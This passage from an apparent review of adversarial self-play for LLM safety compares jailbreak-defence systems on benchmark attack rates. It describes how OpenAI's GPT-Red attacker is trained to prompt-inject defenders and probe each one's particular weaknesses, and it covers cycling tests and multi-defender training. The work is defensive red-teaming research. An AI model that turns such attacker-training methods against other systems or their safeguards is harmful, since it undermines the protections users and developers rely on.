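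They tested three of these components by removing one at a time, with three runs each. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 21.8% with the full method, 32.1% without the head start, 30.4% without separate normalization and 22.9% when the players switched after every step. The first two increases are smaller than the standard deviation between runs without those components, which was 15 to 17 points. All versions trained stably, as judged by helpfulness, so none of the three components on its own explains why GRPO was unstable in AdvGame.

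The table below compares the three systems on a Qwen2.5 7B defender. It gives success rates before and after training because the two research groups measured different rates for the same untrained model.

| System | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, tested by Paulus and colleagues | 31.6% → 16.8% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 36.3% → 36.3% |
| AdvGame with DPO | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% |
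| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 18.8% → 8.1% | 85.9% → 31.7% | 39.3% → 25.7% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8% → 4.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% |

The larger attacker produced a more robust defender, as expected if its attacks came closer to the worst case. AdvGRPO reduced attack success least on DAN, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is because its attacker had a narrow range.

Bullwinkel and colleagues could not widen the attacker's range of strategies by making its wording more random. In a test against a frozen GPT-4.1, a bonus for randomness raised the entropy of the attacker's word choices from 1.02 to 1.60 and cut its success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacks still followed a few strategies. Another method kept the entropy steady and left the diversity unchanged. They conclude that the reward would have to favour new strategies directly.

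### GPT-Red: self-play against many defenders

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, applied self-play at OpenAI on a much larger scale, mainly against prompt injection. GPT-Red is the attacker, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. One round of self-play has five steps:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a part of the input that the attacker may edit.
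2. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits one.
3. The program checks that the submission respects the rules. An invalid one earns nothing.
4. The defender works on the task with the submitted text in place. The attacker earns reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender if it completes the original task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The second step puts a search inside each round, so the attacker learns how to search as well as what to submit.

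Wallace and colleagues studied the dynamics in smaller, controlled runs in which the attacker tried to make the defender break a higher-priority instruction. The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategies and recovered when the attacker found new ones. The defender's robustness on held-out tests rose roughly monotonically. It rose faster and ended higher than when the defender trained against frozen attackers, even ones that could refine their drafts.

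### Testing for cycles with a table of checkpoints

Dips and recoveries alone do not show that either player is improving, because a pair that cycles between two strategies produces the same curve. Testing every saved attacker checkpoint against every saved defender checkpoint can distinguish the two cases.

The next table shows two invented runs. An attack succeeds 90% of the time if the defender has no protection against it and 10% of the time if it does. In the run with progress, each attacker finds a new kind of attack, and each defender adds protection against it while keeping its earlier protections. In the run with cycling, there are only two kinds of attack, and the defender loses its protection against one when it learns to resist the other.

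| | Progress: defender 1 | defender 2 | defender 3 | Cycling: defender 1 | defender 2 | defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Attacker 2 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Attacker 3 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

In both runs, each attacker succeeds 90% of the time against the current defender and 10% of the time against the next one, so the training curves are identical. The runs differ in the other pairings. In the run with progress, attacker 3 beats defender 2, and attacker 1 fails against defender 3. In the run with cycling, attacker 3 fails against defender 2 because it has returned to an attack that defender 2 resists, and attacker 1 beats defender 3 because defender 3 has lost its protection against that attacker.

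The entries for later attackers against earlier defenders thus show whether the attacker has forgotten anything, and those for earlier attackers against later defenders show whether the defender has. The defender may keep forgetting how to resist some strategies even when the attacker remembers them all.

Wallace and colleagues made such a table for one instruction-following task. Later attacker checkpoints did almost monotonically better against all the defender checkpoints, which is strong evidence that the attacker was not cycling in that run. Wallace and colleagues do not claim that later defenders resisted every earlier attacker better. The defender's held-out robustness rose, which makes large-scale forgetting unlikely, but this measure is an average over several tests and could hide a loss on one of them.

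The table also comes from a controlled run with a small defender, not from GPT-Red's full training. Early checkpoints were poor attackers, so part of the pattern may be a weak attacker gaining general skill, and cycling could still begin once that skill stops growing. The table cannot rule out cycles through strategies that none of the saved models found. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, where paper looks stronger to someone who has seen only rock and paper.

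### Several defenders instead of one

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Training the attacker alone improved it mainly against the defender it trained on, weakened it against held-out defenders, and made it more likely to collapse. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different types of attack.

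This resembles fictitious play in that the attacker faces a mixture of opponents, but here the attacker can query the defender it faces and adapt, so it does not need one strategy that works on average. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that succeeded against one did not always work on the other eight. The attacker had evidently learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. If all the defenders share a weakness, a single strategy can still be the best response, so the defenders have to differ for the remedy to work.

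### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

Wallace and colleagues trained the final version of GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5, against past OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. They then used its attacks to help train the next model, GPT-5.6. This is looser than full self-play, because GPT-Red did not keep learning as GPT-5.6 adapted to it. Precursors of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for each production model since GPT-5.2, so the attacker and defender do take turns, but each turn takes about as long as developing a model.

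GPT-5.6 was more robust than earlier OpenAI models in every evaluation. On an internal copy of a 2025 prompt injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against it less than 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues also divided GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. On this test and on tasks held out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. It also resisted essentially all the human-written attacks from the contest, so it is unlikely to have learned only to recognize GPT-Red's style.

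These results measure GPT-5.6 against an attacker that had not trained against it. Training a new attacker against the finished model would give a closer estimate of its worst case. Grnarova and colleagues estimated the max function of a GAN in a similar way. The new attacker might do considerably better, because GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks from a precursor of GPT-Red, and GPT-Red reliably broke it after training against it.
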